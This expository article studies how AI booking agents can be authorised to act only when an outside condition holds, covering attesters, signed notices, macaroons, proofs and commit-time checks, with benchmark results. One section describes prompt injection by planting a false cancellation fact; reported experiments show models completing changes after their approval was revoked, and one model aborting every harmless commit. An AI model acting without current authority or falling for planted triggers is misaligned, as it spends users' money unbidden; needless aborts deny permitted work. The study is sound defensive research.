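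TrustedProps(e) = properties(e) ∩ Cap(source(e))

so a piece of evidence e establishes a property only if e claims it and the profile of its source, Cap(source(e)), allows it. In the strict version, the system rejects any item that claims more than its source's profile permits. For example, a software test can't establish that a human gave authority. A traveller's system could let the airport's departure board establish that flight 417 is cancelled, but not when the airline cancelled it. The board alone would then be too little, because the rule has an 18:00 deadline.

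### How well agents watch for events

The agent is the easiest attester to set up, because the traveller needs no arrangement with anyone else. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), a project of Microsoft Research and the University of Florida, measures how well agents do this job. It uses imitations of ten popular web applications, including email, calendars and share trading, with ten tasks for each. During a task, the application replays a scripted series of events over ten minutes.

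In 38 of the 100 tasks, the agent only has to watch for an event and report it, such as a share price reaching $500. In 42 tasks, it must also do something, such as open each conversation to look for an attachment. In the other 20, the event never happens, and the agent succeeds only if it is still waiting when the time runs out.

Maldaner and colleagues gave each model one of two ways to wait. With `sleep`, the agent pauses for a time it chooses and then looks again. With `wait_for`, it describes a condition, and a simple program copies the page's text every second and sends any changes to the model, which judges whether they meet the condition.

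| Model and tool | All tasks | Watch only | Watch and act | Event never occurs | Median cost | Median reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, `wait_for` | 75% | 92% | 50% | 95% | $0.23 | 52 s |
| GPT-5.4, `sleep` | 68% | 76% | 60% | 70% | $1.17 | 42 s |
| GPT-4o, `wait_for` | 48% | 63% | 12% | 95% | $0.13 | 23 s |
| GPT-4o, `sleep` | 46% | 53% | 14% | 100% | $0.29 | 49 s |
| Qwen 3.5:9B, `wait_for` | 48% | 50% | 24% | 95% | $0.01 | 60 s |
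| Qwen 3.5:9B, `sleep` | 49% | 39% | 36% | 95% | $0.02 | 124 s |

Reaction times of about a minute would be good enough for rebooking a flight. The results on tasks in which nothing happens are more worrying, because GPT-5.4 with `sleep` ended 6 of the 20 early. However, the benchmark counts any early stop as a failure, so this 30% failure rate is not a rate of false reports. The logs show that the model sometimes stopped while correctly reporting that it had found nothing. An agent that never reported anything would pass all 20 tasks, so a high score doesn't show that an agent can detect events. With only 20 tasks, one failure is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere between about 0.1% and 25%.

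Longer waits widened the gap between the tools. When Maldaner and colleagues lengthened the tasks to up to 40 minutes, GPT-5.4 completed 69 with `wait_for` and 56 with `sleep`, at median costs of $0.48 and $4.65. One task with `sleep` cost $31.15. Most of the failures with `sleep` happened because the model gave up too soon, though it was slightly more likely to miss the event with `wait_for`. A permission that runs from noon on Wednesday to 18:00 on Friday lasts about 80 times as long as the longest of these tasks.

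GPT-5.4 ran at its "low" reasoning setting, so a current model might well do better. The conditions were also easier than the traveller's in one respect, because most of them stay true once they become true, as when an email arrives. The benchmark seldom tests anything like a flight that the airline cancels and then reinstates. Maldaner and colleagues leave such short-lived conditions to later work. They also cite Gaia2, an earlier benchmark with 1,120 scenarios, where GPT-5 solved 42.1% overall but none of the tasks that depended on timing. The best model on those tasks, Claude 4 Sonnet, solved 8.5% of them.

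Later work changes what wakes the agent. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) describes a separate watcher model that looks at the screen and estimates probabilities for a fixed list of questions, such as whether an error or a new dialog has appeared. If p_q(t) is the probability for question q at time t, the system interrupts the agent at the first moment when

max p_q(t) ≥ τ

over the questions in the list, where τ is a fixed threshold. Just before the agent clicks on something, the watcher also estimates whether the target is still valid. The rule is easy to inspect, but a longer list of questions can only raise the maximum, so more questions mean more false alarms unless the threshold rises as well.

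A benchmark can also test whether the agent acts too early or too late. Each scenario in *HALO* (2026) must include a point when it would be unacceptably early to act and a later point when it would be unacceptably late. For flight 417, the first could be when a strike is rumoured and the second when the last seat sells. *HALO* tests agents that offer help unprompted, so it measures judgement about when to step in more than obedience to a stated condition. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) finds hardly any measurement of whether an agent can distinguish a trigger it may still act on from one whose authorisation has lapsed. The few relevant benchmarks test whether the agent remembers the condition.

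### Planted triggers

A booking agent that reads incoming text to decide whether the trigger has occurred is exposed to prompt injection. A conditional authorisation makes the attack simpler because the traveller has already supplied the instruction, so the attacker only has to add a false fact, such as a sentence stating that the airline has withdrawn flight 417. A filter that searches for hidden commands would miss that sentence because it contains no command.

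The statement that the trigger has occurred should come from an attester that the agent cannot influence. The agent should not hold the attester's signing key, write to the records that the attester reads, or choose which service counts as the attester. Preferably, it should not carry the message either, because even if it can't change the wording of a signed notice, it can deliver a cancellation and leave out the reinstatement that followed. If the decision point asks the status service directly, a deceived agent can only request a purchase too early and be refused.

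An outside attester, such as a flight status service, can be misled by the same planted sentence as the booking agent if it uses a language model to summarise news pages. Even a reliable attester can't prevent an attacker from trying to steer the agent towards a particular overpriced ticket after a genuine cancellation, though the $900 limit caps the damage.

### What a signature proves

The airline could send the decision point a signed event notice. The notice would name the flight and its date, state that the airline has cancelled it, and give separate times for the cancellation and for the notice. The airline computes a digital signature from this text with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The decision point would then:

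1. look up the public key of the attester that the traveller's rule names, ignoring any key supplied with the notice;
2. check the signature, which fails if anybody has changed a character;
3. compare the flight number, date and cancellation time with the rule;
4. check that the notice is recent enough and that no later notice replaces it.

If the signature is valid, somebody with the airline's private key signed exactly this text. The text can still be wrong, because an employee may have cancelled flight 471 and typed 417, or a thief may have stolen the key and signed a false statement.

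*SCITT AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026), an Internet-Draft, defines a format for signed records of what agents do. A receipt marked EXECUTED means only that the system sent or attempted the action. Toraman separates three claims that readers might otherwise merge: a named principal approved this exact action beforehand, a downstream system reported the outcome, and a witness observed the effect. Any of these can be false while the others are true. Toraman writes that "a report is not an effect". For example, an airline's cancellation notice is a report, while a passenger standing at the closed gate has observed the effect.

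Each receipt in his format also has a number and contains a hash of the previous one, so a verifier can detect a missing record in the middle of a sequence. Suppose the airline numbered its notices about flight 417 in this way, with the cancellation as number 8 and the reinstatement as number 9. A verifier given 1 to 7 and 9 would see the gap, but a set containing 1 to 8 would look complete. The verifier could then find out about number 9 only from elsewhere, such as a separately signed statement of the latest number, and the person presenting the notices might withhold that too.

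The numbering also doesn't stop the airline from signing two different histories and showing one to the traveller and the other to an insurer. Timestamps don't help, because the airline chooses them. Detecting the second history requires an outside register or witness.

A missing notice needs equal care. Toraman forbids a verifier to turn "I received no acceptable evidence" into "it did not happen", and defines four results to keep the cases apart:

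| Result | Meaning | Possible case for flight 417 |
|---|---|---|
| NOT_CLAIMED | The producer made no claim on the point | The airline's feed reports only gates and boarding times |
| NOT_PROVIDED | A claim may exist, but the verifier has no acceptable evidence of it | The agent mentions a notice but doesn't hand it over |
| NOT_APPLICABLE | The point does not arise | The record concerns a hotel booking |
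| INDETERMINATE | The evidence does not settle the question | Two notices with the same number disagree |

A system that fails closed refuses the purchase in all four cases, but the traveller would fix them differently, with another query for NOT_PROVIDED and another attester for NOT_CLAIMED.

Signed records from the decision point have a similar limit. *CATP* (2026) describes authorisation receipts that copy the policy and action details at the time of the decision, so later edits to the policy can't change the record. Such a receipt is good evidence of what the system decided if one trusts the computer that produced it, but it can't independently prove that the computer recorded the decision accurately or carried out the steps in the order claimed.

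### A token that needs a second token

Macaroons, which Google researchers and academic colleagues introduced in 2014, are digital tokens that can name the attester in the permission itself. Any holder can add restrictions, called caveats, to a macaroon, but nobody can remove them. The service that receives the token checks ordinary caveats itself. A third-party caveat names another service, which must issue a second token, called a discharge, before the first one works.

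The construction uses HMAC, a function that turns a key and a text into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key or work backwards from the code to the key. With a flight-status service as the third party, the traveller's instruction works like this:

1. The payment service has a secret key K. It gives the traveller's app a token with an identifier and the signature s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier).
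2. The app adds two caveats. It computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "price at most $900") and s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "purchase before 20:00 on Friday").
3. The app picks a random key k and encrypts it twice. It encrypts k with s₂ to produce v. It also encrypts k together with the condition "flight 417 on this date, cancelled before 18:00" so that only the status service can read the result, c. Then it computes s₃ = HMAC(s₂, v ‖ c), where ‖ means joining two texts, and gives the agent the token with s₃ as its only signature.
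4. When the agent wants to buy, it sends c to the status service. The service decrypts c, reads the condition and consults its records. If the airline has cancelled, it issues a discharge with d₀ = HMAC(k, c) and adds a caveat of its own, such as d₁ = HMAC(d₀, "valid until 17:30").
5. The agent ties the discharge to this particular token by hashing s₃ and d₁ together, and sends everything to the payment service with the proposed $640 purchase.
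6. The payment service recomputes s₀ to s₃ from K. It uses s₂ to decrypt v, which gives it k, and uses k to check the discharge. It also compares the price and the time with the caveats.

The agent can't remove the third-party caveat, because it can't compute s₂ from the s₃ it holds. It can't write its own discharge either, because that requires k, which is encrypted in v and c. If the status service is offline or finds no cancellation, the agent has no discharge and the payment service refuses. The design therefore fails closed without a special rule for missing data.

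The payment service can see that the status service discharged a condition, but it can't read the condition. Although this protects the traveller's privacy, it also means the payment service can't notice if the app wrote the wrong date into the condition.

Macaroons are also poor evidence in a dispute. The app chose k, the status service received it and the payment service can recover it, so any of the three could have produced the discharge, and a resolver couldn't tell which did. A digital signature is better evidence because only one party has the private key. The status service could include a signed notice with each discharge. The payment service could then check the discharge quickly, and the traveller could show the notice to a resolver.

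### Proving what a website displayed

An airline may offer neither signed notices nor discharges, but it will have a website. The agent can visit it over HTTPS and be confident that the page came from the airline, but it can't use a recording of the connection to prove this to anyone else. The agent's computer and the airline's server protect the page with keys they share, so the agent could use the same keys to fabricate a page.

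Researchers have found several ways around this. Town Crier, from 2016, uses an enclave, a protected part of a processor whose contents the computer's owner cannot read or change. A program in the enclave opens the connection, extracts the flight status and signs it with a key that never leaves the enclave. The processor also produces evidence of which program is running. The traveller must then trust the processor's protections, in this case Intel's SGX, which security researchers have broken several times.

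DECO, from 2020, needs no special hardware or changes to the airline's server. The agent and a verifier each hold a share of the key that authenticates the airline's data, so the agent can't fabricate a page on its own. The agent commits to the encrypted reply before the verifier reveals its share. The agent can then prove a single fact about the page, such as a status field that reads "cancelled", without showing the traveller's name or booking code.

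TLSNotary, an open-source project, splits the visitor's side of a connection to a website between two parties. The second party can serve as a notary and sign a statement that others can check later. They have to trust the notary, because it could collude with the agent and sign a session that never took place.

These methods prove that a given server sent a given text, so their result is only as accurate as the airline's page. If the airline's site hosts a forum or reviews, as many companies' sites do, a visitor's comment that flight 417 is cancelled would also come from the airline's server. A rule that relies on such a proof therefore has to specify the exact address and field, not just the name of the site.

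A data oracle offers this kind of evidence as a service. Oracles were first developed for blockchains, where a contract is a program that cannot open a web page. In a typical design, several operators fetch the data, sign what they found and send it to the program, which accepts a result once enough of them agree. For a number such as a price, the program can take the median. If two of five operators lie, the median still falls within the range of the three honest reports. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a flight was cancelled, the program can require a majority. Some oracles also use bonds and votes to settle contested events. If all the operators copy the same airline feed, they will agree even when the feed is wrong.

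### Proving that a request follows the policy

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, apply cryptographic proof to the permission itself. Their tool is the zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. In their formal model, a valid proof ties together the agent, the exact request, the surrounding context and an applicable policy. Their prototype covers part of this. An agent that wants to act must prove three things to a gateway:

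- It knows the secret that belongs to its public identifier.
- The proof belongs to one plan, which the agent has fixed by publishing a hash of it.
- The plan and the agent's private attributes satisfy a policy written into the proof program.

The gateway separately rejects proofs that it has already accepted or that have expired. A thief therefore can't reuse another agent's proof, and an agent with approval for a $640 seat can't attach the same proof to a $1,040 one. The prototype is fast enough for buying tickets. Over 20 runs, producing a proof took 352 milliseconds on average and checking it took 309, including the time to start the software. The proof is 805 bytes long.

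These figures are for a very small proof program, with 531 arithmetic constraints. The prototype hashes the plan with SHA-256, which normally takes tens of thousands of constraints, so it presumably does this outside the proof. If so, ordinary software has to guarantee that the hash matches the plan that the policy check examined. Nobody has independently audited the program.

The prototype could handle the traveller's price limit, which concerns the plan, but not the cancellation, which is part of the context. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández list this gap as open. In their formal model, the agent publishes a hash of the context, h_c, which the prototype leaves out. Adding h_c would stop the agent from substituting a different context afterwards, but the agent would still supply the original context, so it could commit to a cancellation that never happened and produce a valid proof.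 To prevent that, the policy would have to require a valid airline signature inside the context, so an attester would again be needed.

The prototype also does not tie the proof to what the software does next. A gateway may accept a proof for the $640 seat, and the booking software may then order a different seat. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández show that no proof made beforehand can rule this out, and suggest trusted hardware or signed records of execution instead. The proof is also only partly tied to the policy, because its public part doesn't identify which version of the policy applied.

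### When is the evidence enough?

Even a genuine and relevant notice may not be enough evidence to justify a $900 purchase. *Authorization Evidence Chains* (2026), another Internet-Draft submitted to the IETF, uses the result SATISFIED to mean that the evidence met a named requirement at the time of the check. The component that carries out the action then decides separately whether the action is AUTHORIZED. A related IETF draft, on agent qualification statements, makes the same distinction for evidence about the agent itself. It separates observation, qualification and authorisation, so whoever relies on an agent's test results can accept them as evidence but must still decide whether to authorise the exact action.

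Suppose the traveller requires "a signed notice from the airline, less than 15 minutes old". At 17:25 the agent presents one, and the result is SATISFIED. The payment service can still refuse because the seat costs $1,040, the agent has already bought a ticket, or the traveller has withdrawn the permission. A system that merged the trigger check with the payment decision might treat a valid cancellation notice as permission to spend. If something goes wrong, separate records also show whether the system accepted poor evidence or broke a spending rule.

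The amount of evidence needed depends on its use. Another IETF draft, on action evidence graphs, gives the examples of a bank releasing a transfer, an insurer paying a claim and a regulator auditing an agent, which may need different standards for the same documents. The traveller's system could likewise accept one source before holding a seat but require two before buying it.

*The evidence.\* Family* (Msebenzi, 2026) distinguishes two families of statement that a system can demand before an agent acts. The first attests that something about the world is true or false, and the second attests a calibrated level of confidence in a factual claim. A cancellation suits the first family. The second would let a status service report 97% confidence that the cancellation has happened, which is more informative than a true-or-false statement if the figure comes from the service's track record. The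 traveller would then have to decide whether 97% is enough.

### What a second source changes

Small error rates add up when a system keeps checking. Suppose a principal leaves a permission open for 30 days and a source looks for the trigger every hour, which makes 720 checks. If each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent of each other, the chance of at least one false alarm is

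1 − (1 − 0.001)^720 ≈ 51%.

The principal can require two sources to report the event at the same check. If they err independently, the chance that both give a false alarm at a given check is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, and over 720 checks the total is about 0.07%. But if each source detects 95% of real events, both detect only 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. The agent would fail to act on nearly one real cancellation in ten. Other rules strike different balances:

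| Rule | At least one false alarm in 720 checks | Real events detected |
|---|---|---|
| One source | 51% | 95% |
| Either of two sources | 76% | 99.75% |
| Both of two sources | 0.07% | 90% |
| At least two of three sources | 0.2% | 99.3% |

Two out of three is clearly the best of these if the traveller can find three independent sources. A stricter rule for conflicting evidence would remove much of the advantage. In *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, a single contradictory report blocks a mandatory claim, however many others support it. Under that rule, if sources report "on schedule" when they miss a cancellation, all three would have to detect it, and the system would detect only 86% of real cancellations. If a source that misses it reports nothing, the other two are still enough because nothing contradicts them.

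Flight 417 needs fewer checks, one an hour from noon on Wednesday to 18:00 on Friday, or 54 in total. Over that period, a single source would have about a 5% chance of giving a false alarm. Cancellations are also rare. If the airline cancels 2% of such flights, a single source would correctly report a cancellation for about 1.9% of flights, so nearly three out of four alarms would be false. If two independent sources had to agree, almost every alarm would be genuine.

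The gain depends on how close together the two reports must arrive. If the system keeps an unconfirmed alarm for 24 hours while it waits for the second source, the chance of a false trigger over the 30 days rises from 0.07% to about 3%. If it keeps alarms for the whole month, two unrelated errors weeks apart are enough to cause a false trigger, and the chance is 0.51 × 0.51, or about 26%. But if it keeps alarms only briefly, a source that updates slowly may confirm a real cancellation too late to count.

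All of this changes if the sources are not independent. When each has a false-alarm rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong at the same check is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

With p = 0.001 and a correlation of only 0.1, the chance of a false trigger over 720 checks is about 7%, a hundred times higher than with independent sources. With a correlation of 1, the sources always make the same mistakes, so the results are the same as for one source, with a 51% chance of a false trigger and a 95% chance of detection.

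Errors at successive checks can be correlated too. A feed that gets stuck on a wrong answer for a day causes fewer separate false alarms, but checking the same feed again five minutes later doesn't confirm the first answer. These calculations don't cover deliberate deception, because an attacker doesn't produce errors at random. If both services copy the airline's feed, one forged entry there makes both wrong.

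Subscribing to a second flight-status service may not provide independent confirmation of a cancellation. Most services repeat what the airline publishes, so their agreement may only show that they copied it correctly. Aircraft tracking is more independent because it detects whether a plane takes off. But it can't show that flight 417 has failed to leave until after the scheduled departure, when the seats the traveller wanted may be gone.

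## What happens if the condition changes before the agent acts?

Buying a ticket takes an agent a few minutes, and the airline can reinstate flight 417 in that time. Suppose the airline cancels the flight at 15:00 on Friday, and the traveller wants a replacement only while it stays cancelled. At 16:28 the agent finds a $640 seat, and the decision point permits the purchase. The agent fills in the passenger's details and picks a baggage allowance. The airline reinstates the flight at 16:30, and the payment service charges the card at 16:31. The authorisation was correct at 16:28 but stale when the card was charged, because the flight was no longer cancelled.

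Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use failure. The traveller could cause one too, by withdrawing the permission at 16:30 because the meeting has moved online. In either case, the agent can still abandon the purchase at no cost until the commit point, the last moment at which a system can stop an action from taking effect. Here, that is just before the payment service makes the charge.

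A second check just before the charge might shorten the gap from three minutes to a tenth of a second, but the airline could still reinstate the flight in that time. To close the gap, the payment service would have to check the condition and make the charge in one atomic operation, which no other change can interrupt. A database can do this by locking the records it reads until it has finished writing. The payment service can't lock the airline's records, so an external condition is harder to protect than a price limit.

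### A purchase that continues on an old token

A system can also overlook a change that the principal makes. OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, lists identity and privilege abuse among the ten main risks of agentic applications. Shajari describes a related case from OWASP's guidance, called "Workflow Authorization Drift". A procurement agent obtains a token that authorises a purchase workflow. The user's spending limit then falls, but the workflow continues on the old token.

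The token records a decision made under the old limit, and lowering the limit doesn't alter tokens the system has already issued. If the traveller lowered the limit from $900 to $400 at 16:30, an agent with a token from 16:28 could still buy the $640 seat.

OWASP recommends authorising each action separately and restricting permissions to one task and a short period. A token that expires after five minutes can be out of date for at most five minutes. Authorising each action separately would catch a limit that fell while the agent was comparing flights, but not one that fell between the authorisation and the charge.

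### One complete justification at the commit point

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes a stricter rule called commit-time authorisation. At the moment an action takes effect, at least one complete and current justification must cover exactly that action. A justification has five parts:

| Part | What must hold at the commit point | Possible entry for the $640 seat |
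|---|---|---|
| Grant | The approval is still in force and covers the exact action | The traveller has not withdrawn the permission |
| Premises | The facts on which the approval depends are current | Flight 417 is still cancelled |
| Dependencies | Every step that had to come first is complete | The agent has saved the cancellation notice |
| Exact binding | The action about to happen is the one that the justification covers | The seat, passenger and price match the permitted request |
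| Eligibility | The route by which the request arrived is still open | The traveller has not stopped this run of the agent |

Every policy must require a grant and an exact binding. It may leave out the other parts if the action doesn't depend on them.

In symbols, a justification is J = (g, P, O, b, e), with one letter for each row of the table. Let c be the exact action and σ the current state of the official records. Then J is valid when

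Valid(σ, c, J) = Shape(J) ∧ Trusted(J) ∧ Coherent(J) ∧ Live(g, c, σ) ∧ Current(P, σ) ∧ Ready(O, σ) ∧ Bound(b, c) ∧ Eligible(e, σ)

Shape(J) is true if J contains every part that the policy requires exactly once. Trusted(J) is true if each part comes with an authentic claim from a source that the policy trusts for it, and Coherent(J) is true if all the claims name the same justification. The remaining five terms are the checks in the table. The enforcement point may let the action through only if

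∃J ∈ K such that Valid(σ, c, J)

where K is the set of justifications presented with the request. One valid justification is enough, even if others have lapsed. If the traveller withdraws the permission but their employer's travel desk has separately approved the same seat at the same price, the purchase can go ahead on the travel desk's approval.

A conditional authorisation can cover the $640 seat even though the grant has to name the whole action and the traveller has never seen that seat. Santos-Grueiro allows standing rules if whoever issues the grant derives a separate claim for each exact action from the rule's recorded scope. The traveller's platform could store "any carrier, up to $900" and issue a claim for this seat at $640 when the agent proposes it.

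### An approval that nobody gave

The Coherent term guards against an error that a system can make even when every fact it receives is authentic and current. Santos-Grueiro gives the example of a work ticket, such as a support desk request, whose version number rises with each change.

1. An approver gives approval 3 for an update to the ticket at version 7.
2. Somebody else edits the ticket, which moves to version 8.
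3. An approver gives approval 4 for the update at version 8, then revokes it.
4. Nobody revokes approval 3.

Approval 3 is live but covers an older version of the ticket, and the approver has withdrawn approval 4, which covered version 8, the current one. A program that checks separately for a live grant and for a claim naming the current version finds approval 3 and the claim issued with approval 4. Both checks pass, so the program updates version 8, although no live approval covers that update.

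It is an error to treat separate checks as sufficient for commit-time authorisation, which requires a single justification that is good in every part (∃ J ∀ part). Separate checks show only that each part has some good justification, which may differ from part to part (∀ part ∃ J).

Something similar could happen to the traveller after a change of itinerary. Suppose the traveller approves a replacement flight that lands at 08:00, and the carrier then moves the landing to noon. The traveller's assistant approves the noon arrival but then changes their mind, and nobody remembers to withdraw the traveller's approval of the original flight. A program that combined that approval, which is still in force, with the assistant's updated itinerary would buy a seat that neither of them wants.

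Santos-Grueiro used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that his rule excludes such combinations. The proof assumes that sources issue claims honestly and never reuse an identifier, and that the policy requires a premise. He found this error only in cases he constructed, so its frequency in real systems is unknown.

His software, CommitGate, collects signed claims from whoever owns each fact and selects a valid justification. The agent can pass on a justification's identifier but can't obtain or alter the claims. This selection is provisional, because a fact may change a moment later. The service that applies the action therefore has to check the action's authority again in the same atomic operation as the action.

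### When the approval and the resource have different owners

A service can make this final check alone only if it controls all the relevant records. In the flight 417 purchase, the traveller's platform holds the permission, the airline holds the flight status, and the payment service controls the card. If the traveller rebooked with the same airline, its system could in principle lock the status of flight 417 while selling the new seat, but a different carrier's system couldn't.

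When the approval and the resource have different owners, Santos-Grueiro uses a single-use reservation:

1. CommitGate selects a valid justification for the action.
2. The approval service checks the justification and issues a reservation. The reservation names the exact action, the version of the resource, the policy version and an expiry time, and includes a random number that is valid only once.
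3. The service that owns the resource checks the reservation, applies the action and marks the number as used, all in one atomic operation.

An agent with a reservation for the $640 seat can't use it for an $880 seat, or use it twice. But the reservation remains usable even if the approver changes their mind. If it lasts for a time τ and each clock is within ε of a common time, the action can take effect up to τ + 2ε after the approval service issued the reservation. With τ = 10 seconds, the traveller could withdraw permission after one second and the agent could still buy the ticket eight seconds later. The agent could also still buy it if the airline reinstated the flight during that time. Santos-Grueiro notes that immediate revocation would require revocable reservations or services that coordinate the final step.

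He compared reservations with simpler defences in a workflow with separate approval and ticket services. Each entry in this table summarises 15 runs per method, all with the same outcome:

| Event | No check | Check of the ticket version only | Second check of both services | Reservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval lapses before the second check | Applied without authority | Applied without authority | Refused | Refused |
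| Approval lapses after the second check | Applied without authority | Applied without authority | Applied without authority | Refused |
| A fresh approval covers the same action | Applied with authority | Applied with authority | Applied with authority | Applied with authority |

In these runs, the approval always lapsed before the approval service issued a reservation, so the service could refuse to issue one. Santos-Grueiro used only a simulated clock to test the harder case, in which the approval lapses while a reservation is active. At tick 10, the approval service issued a reservation that expired at tick 12. After a revocation at tick 11, the ticket service still accepted the reservation at tick 12 and refused it at tick 13.

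A short expiry limits the harm from a late revocation, but reservations may then expire before anyone can use them. When sixteen workers shared one client process, almost no 100-millisecond reservations could be used in time, because the median delay between issue and use was 342 milliseconds. Giving each worker its own process cut the delay to about 21 milliseconds, and over 95% of the actions on separate records then finished in time. With a 300-millisecond expiry, at least 99.69% finished in time in every repetition.

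A longer expiry doesn't help if many agents want to change the same record. When sixteen workers competed for one record, only one succeeded each time, because the first change raised the version number and made the other fifteen reservations obsolete. After a flight is cancelled, hundreds of booking agents may want seats on the next one. If that whole flight had a single version number, each sale would raise it and force nearly all the agents to start again. Giving each seat its own version number would avoid most of these restarts.

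### Approvals that failed in real products

Santos-Grueiro examined 17 security advisories (public notices of flaws) for Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code to see how approvals fail in practice. All three products let a model run commands on a user's computer. Their vendors have fixed all 17 flaws.

In twelve of the advisories, the product did something the approval had never covered, although nothing had changed since the approval. For example, Cursor showed users a command but hid some of its arguments, and Claude Code could install a version of a plugin that the user had not approved. In the other five, the facts on which the approval depended changed before the product acted. OpenClaw could run an approved script after somebody had rewritten it, and could carry out a queued action after an operator had tightened the policy. The queued action closely resembles OWASP's purchase workflow.

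Rechecking outside facts would therefore not have fixed most of these flaws. Preventing the 12 mismatches required an approval that fully described the action and a product that kept to that approval. The advisories don't show how common either problem is, because Santos-Grueiro selected them by fixed rules rather than at random, and 13 of the 17 concern OpenClaw.

He also found that two widely used tools for building agents, LangChain and the OpenHands SDK, execute approved calls without rechecking the approval or any outside facts. OpenAI's Agents SDK does look up the decision again at execution and ties it to the call's identifier and arguments.

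### Whether models notice the change

A model might notice for itself that an approval has lapsed. To test this, Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks that involved lasting changes to local services, such as updating records. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions attached to it still held. Partway through each run, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status.

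The table shows how many runs ended with the task complete but without authority:

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which the model used the status tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
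| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's cyber misuse filter blocked 107 of its 288 runs across the study, so its results come from a selected group of tasks.

The results for runs without a signal partly reflect the experiment's design. In 22 of the 36 runs, no tool could have revealed the change, so any agent that finished the task necessarily acted without authority. In the other 14, the agent could have discovered the change by reading the record again or waiting for a step to finish. GPT-5.6 Sol still completed 8 of these without authority, and Gemma completed 13.

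Notices helped every model, and the three strongest almost always obeyed them. Twelve of Qwen's fifteen failures with a notice occurred because it sent the final change together with the preparatory step, before any notice could arrive. The status tool substantially helped only GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the other models seldom used it. A booking platform should therefore send the agent a reinstatement notice without waiting for it to ask. The platform would still need a check at the commit point, because the airline can reinstate the flight after the agent last checks its status.

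Models can also be too cautious. In a separate test, each model saw the result of a validity check and had to commit or abort. Qwen committed in 207 of the 215 cases in which the check had failed. GPT-5.6 Sol committed in only 4 of those cases, but it also aborted all 54 harmless ones. Its reason was that somebody should check again, which the test didn't allow.

Ordinary benchmarks can miss this problem. Santos-Grueiro took three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a test of agents that use tools, and revoked the customer's permission just before the first change to the database. Every model except Qwen still made the change in every run, and the official scorer gave them full marks because it checks only the final database.

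### What a check at the commit point prevented

In a test closer to everyday work, agents on the OpenHands platform had to fix old bugs in Requests, a Python library, and publish the result. Santos-Grueiro's release service controlled separate permissions for production (the live version) and staging (a trial version). Agents had instructions to publish to staging if they lost the production permission. In some runs, the service withdrew that permission after the agent had read it.

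On a service that checked only whether the code was in the expected version, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet succeeded in all twelve attempts to publish to production after losing permission. On the protected service, no publications went through without permission, and all twelve that still had permission succeeded. When agents on the protected service lost permission without notice, they published to staging in eleven of twelve runs and stopped in the other. The code passed its tests every time, even when its publication was unauthorised, so testing the result would not have revealed the problem.

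Qwen and Gemma rarely reached the point of publishing, so their runs show little about either service. The zero for the protected service also follows from its design, since it refuses any publication without a current permission. The more informative result is that the agents usually found the permitted alternative after a refusal. A traveller could likewise name a fallback, such as a free hold on a seat, in case the agent loses permission to buy.

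In the LangChain test, LangChain shows a person the current state when the model requests a change, waits for approval, and then executes the change without checking again. Even a careful model cannot intervene, because it has no turn between approval and execution. Santos-Grueiro altered the facts during the wait in 23 runs, and LangChain carried out all 28 resulting writes without authority. With his adapter, the system refused all 28 writes in the matching runs. After refusals, the four larger models always read the current state first, and they later made 19 authorised changes and no unauthorised ones.

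An agent can make its own authorisation stale. In another LangChain case, all five models put two changes into one message, both approved for version 7 of a ticket. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the approval for the second no longer applied. LangChain made both changes anyway, but the protected version refused the second. The traveller faces the same risk if an agent proposes two replacement tickets in one message and the first purchase uses up the permission.

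Strict checks can also block actions when the change is harmless. In one LangChain case, the approval was tied to the version of the whole ticket, so a change to a field the agent hadn't read blocked the update. In a separate test with nine harmless changes, checking version counters for the whole service blocked all nine actions, while checking only claims about the relevant facts blocked none. If a platform tied the traveller's permission to every detail of flight 417's record, an updated gate number would block the purchase of the $640 seat.

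CommitGate added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the initial check, and less than a millisecond on average to a complete process that took 47 to 57 milliseconds. Santos-Grueiro measured these differences against a simpler program that applied the same policy and used the same kind of reservation, so they don't include the time the protection itself takes. In his tests, a service that performed all the checks itself was just as safe as one behind CommitGate.

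### Authority with a version number

Commit-time authorisation checks a single action against the facts that justify it. Shajari's assurance-conditioned authorisation instead keeps an up-to-date record of how much authority the agent should have. Valid, applicable evidence supports claims, such as that a trading strategy is safe, and policy turns those claims into limits on the agent's authority. That authority can never exceed the ceiling the principal has set.

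In Shajari's example of a market disruption, earlier tests of the strategy remain valid but no longer apply. The claim they supported therefore loses support, and the policy may cut the agent's limits. A change in the agent can have a similar effect. If an operator replaces the agent's model, an evaluation of the old model may no longer apply.

Shajari gives the agent's current authority A a version number, the authority epoch, which rises only when the authority itself changes:

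Epoch_after = Epoch_before + 1 if A_after ≠ A_before, and Epoch_after = Epoch_before otherwise.

Each authorised action carries the epoch under which the system permitted it. In Shajari's example, the system authorises an order under epoch 41 and places it in a queue. Before the order leaves the queue, new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit, and the epoch becomes 42. The enforcement point rejects the order because epoch 41 is out of date. The agent may apply again, but the order then needs full authorisation under epoch 42. Nobody edited the policy, so a system that reacted only to policy changes would have let the order through.

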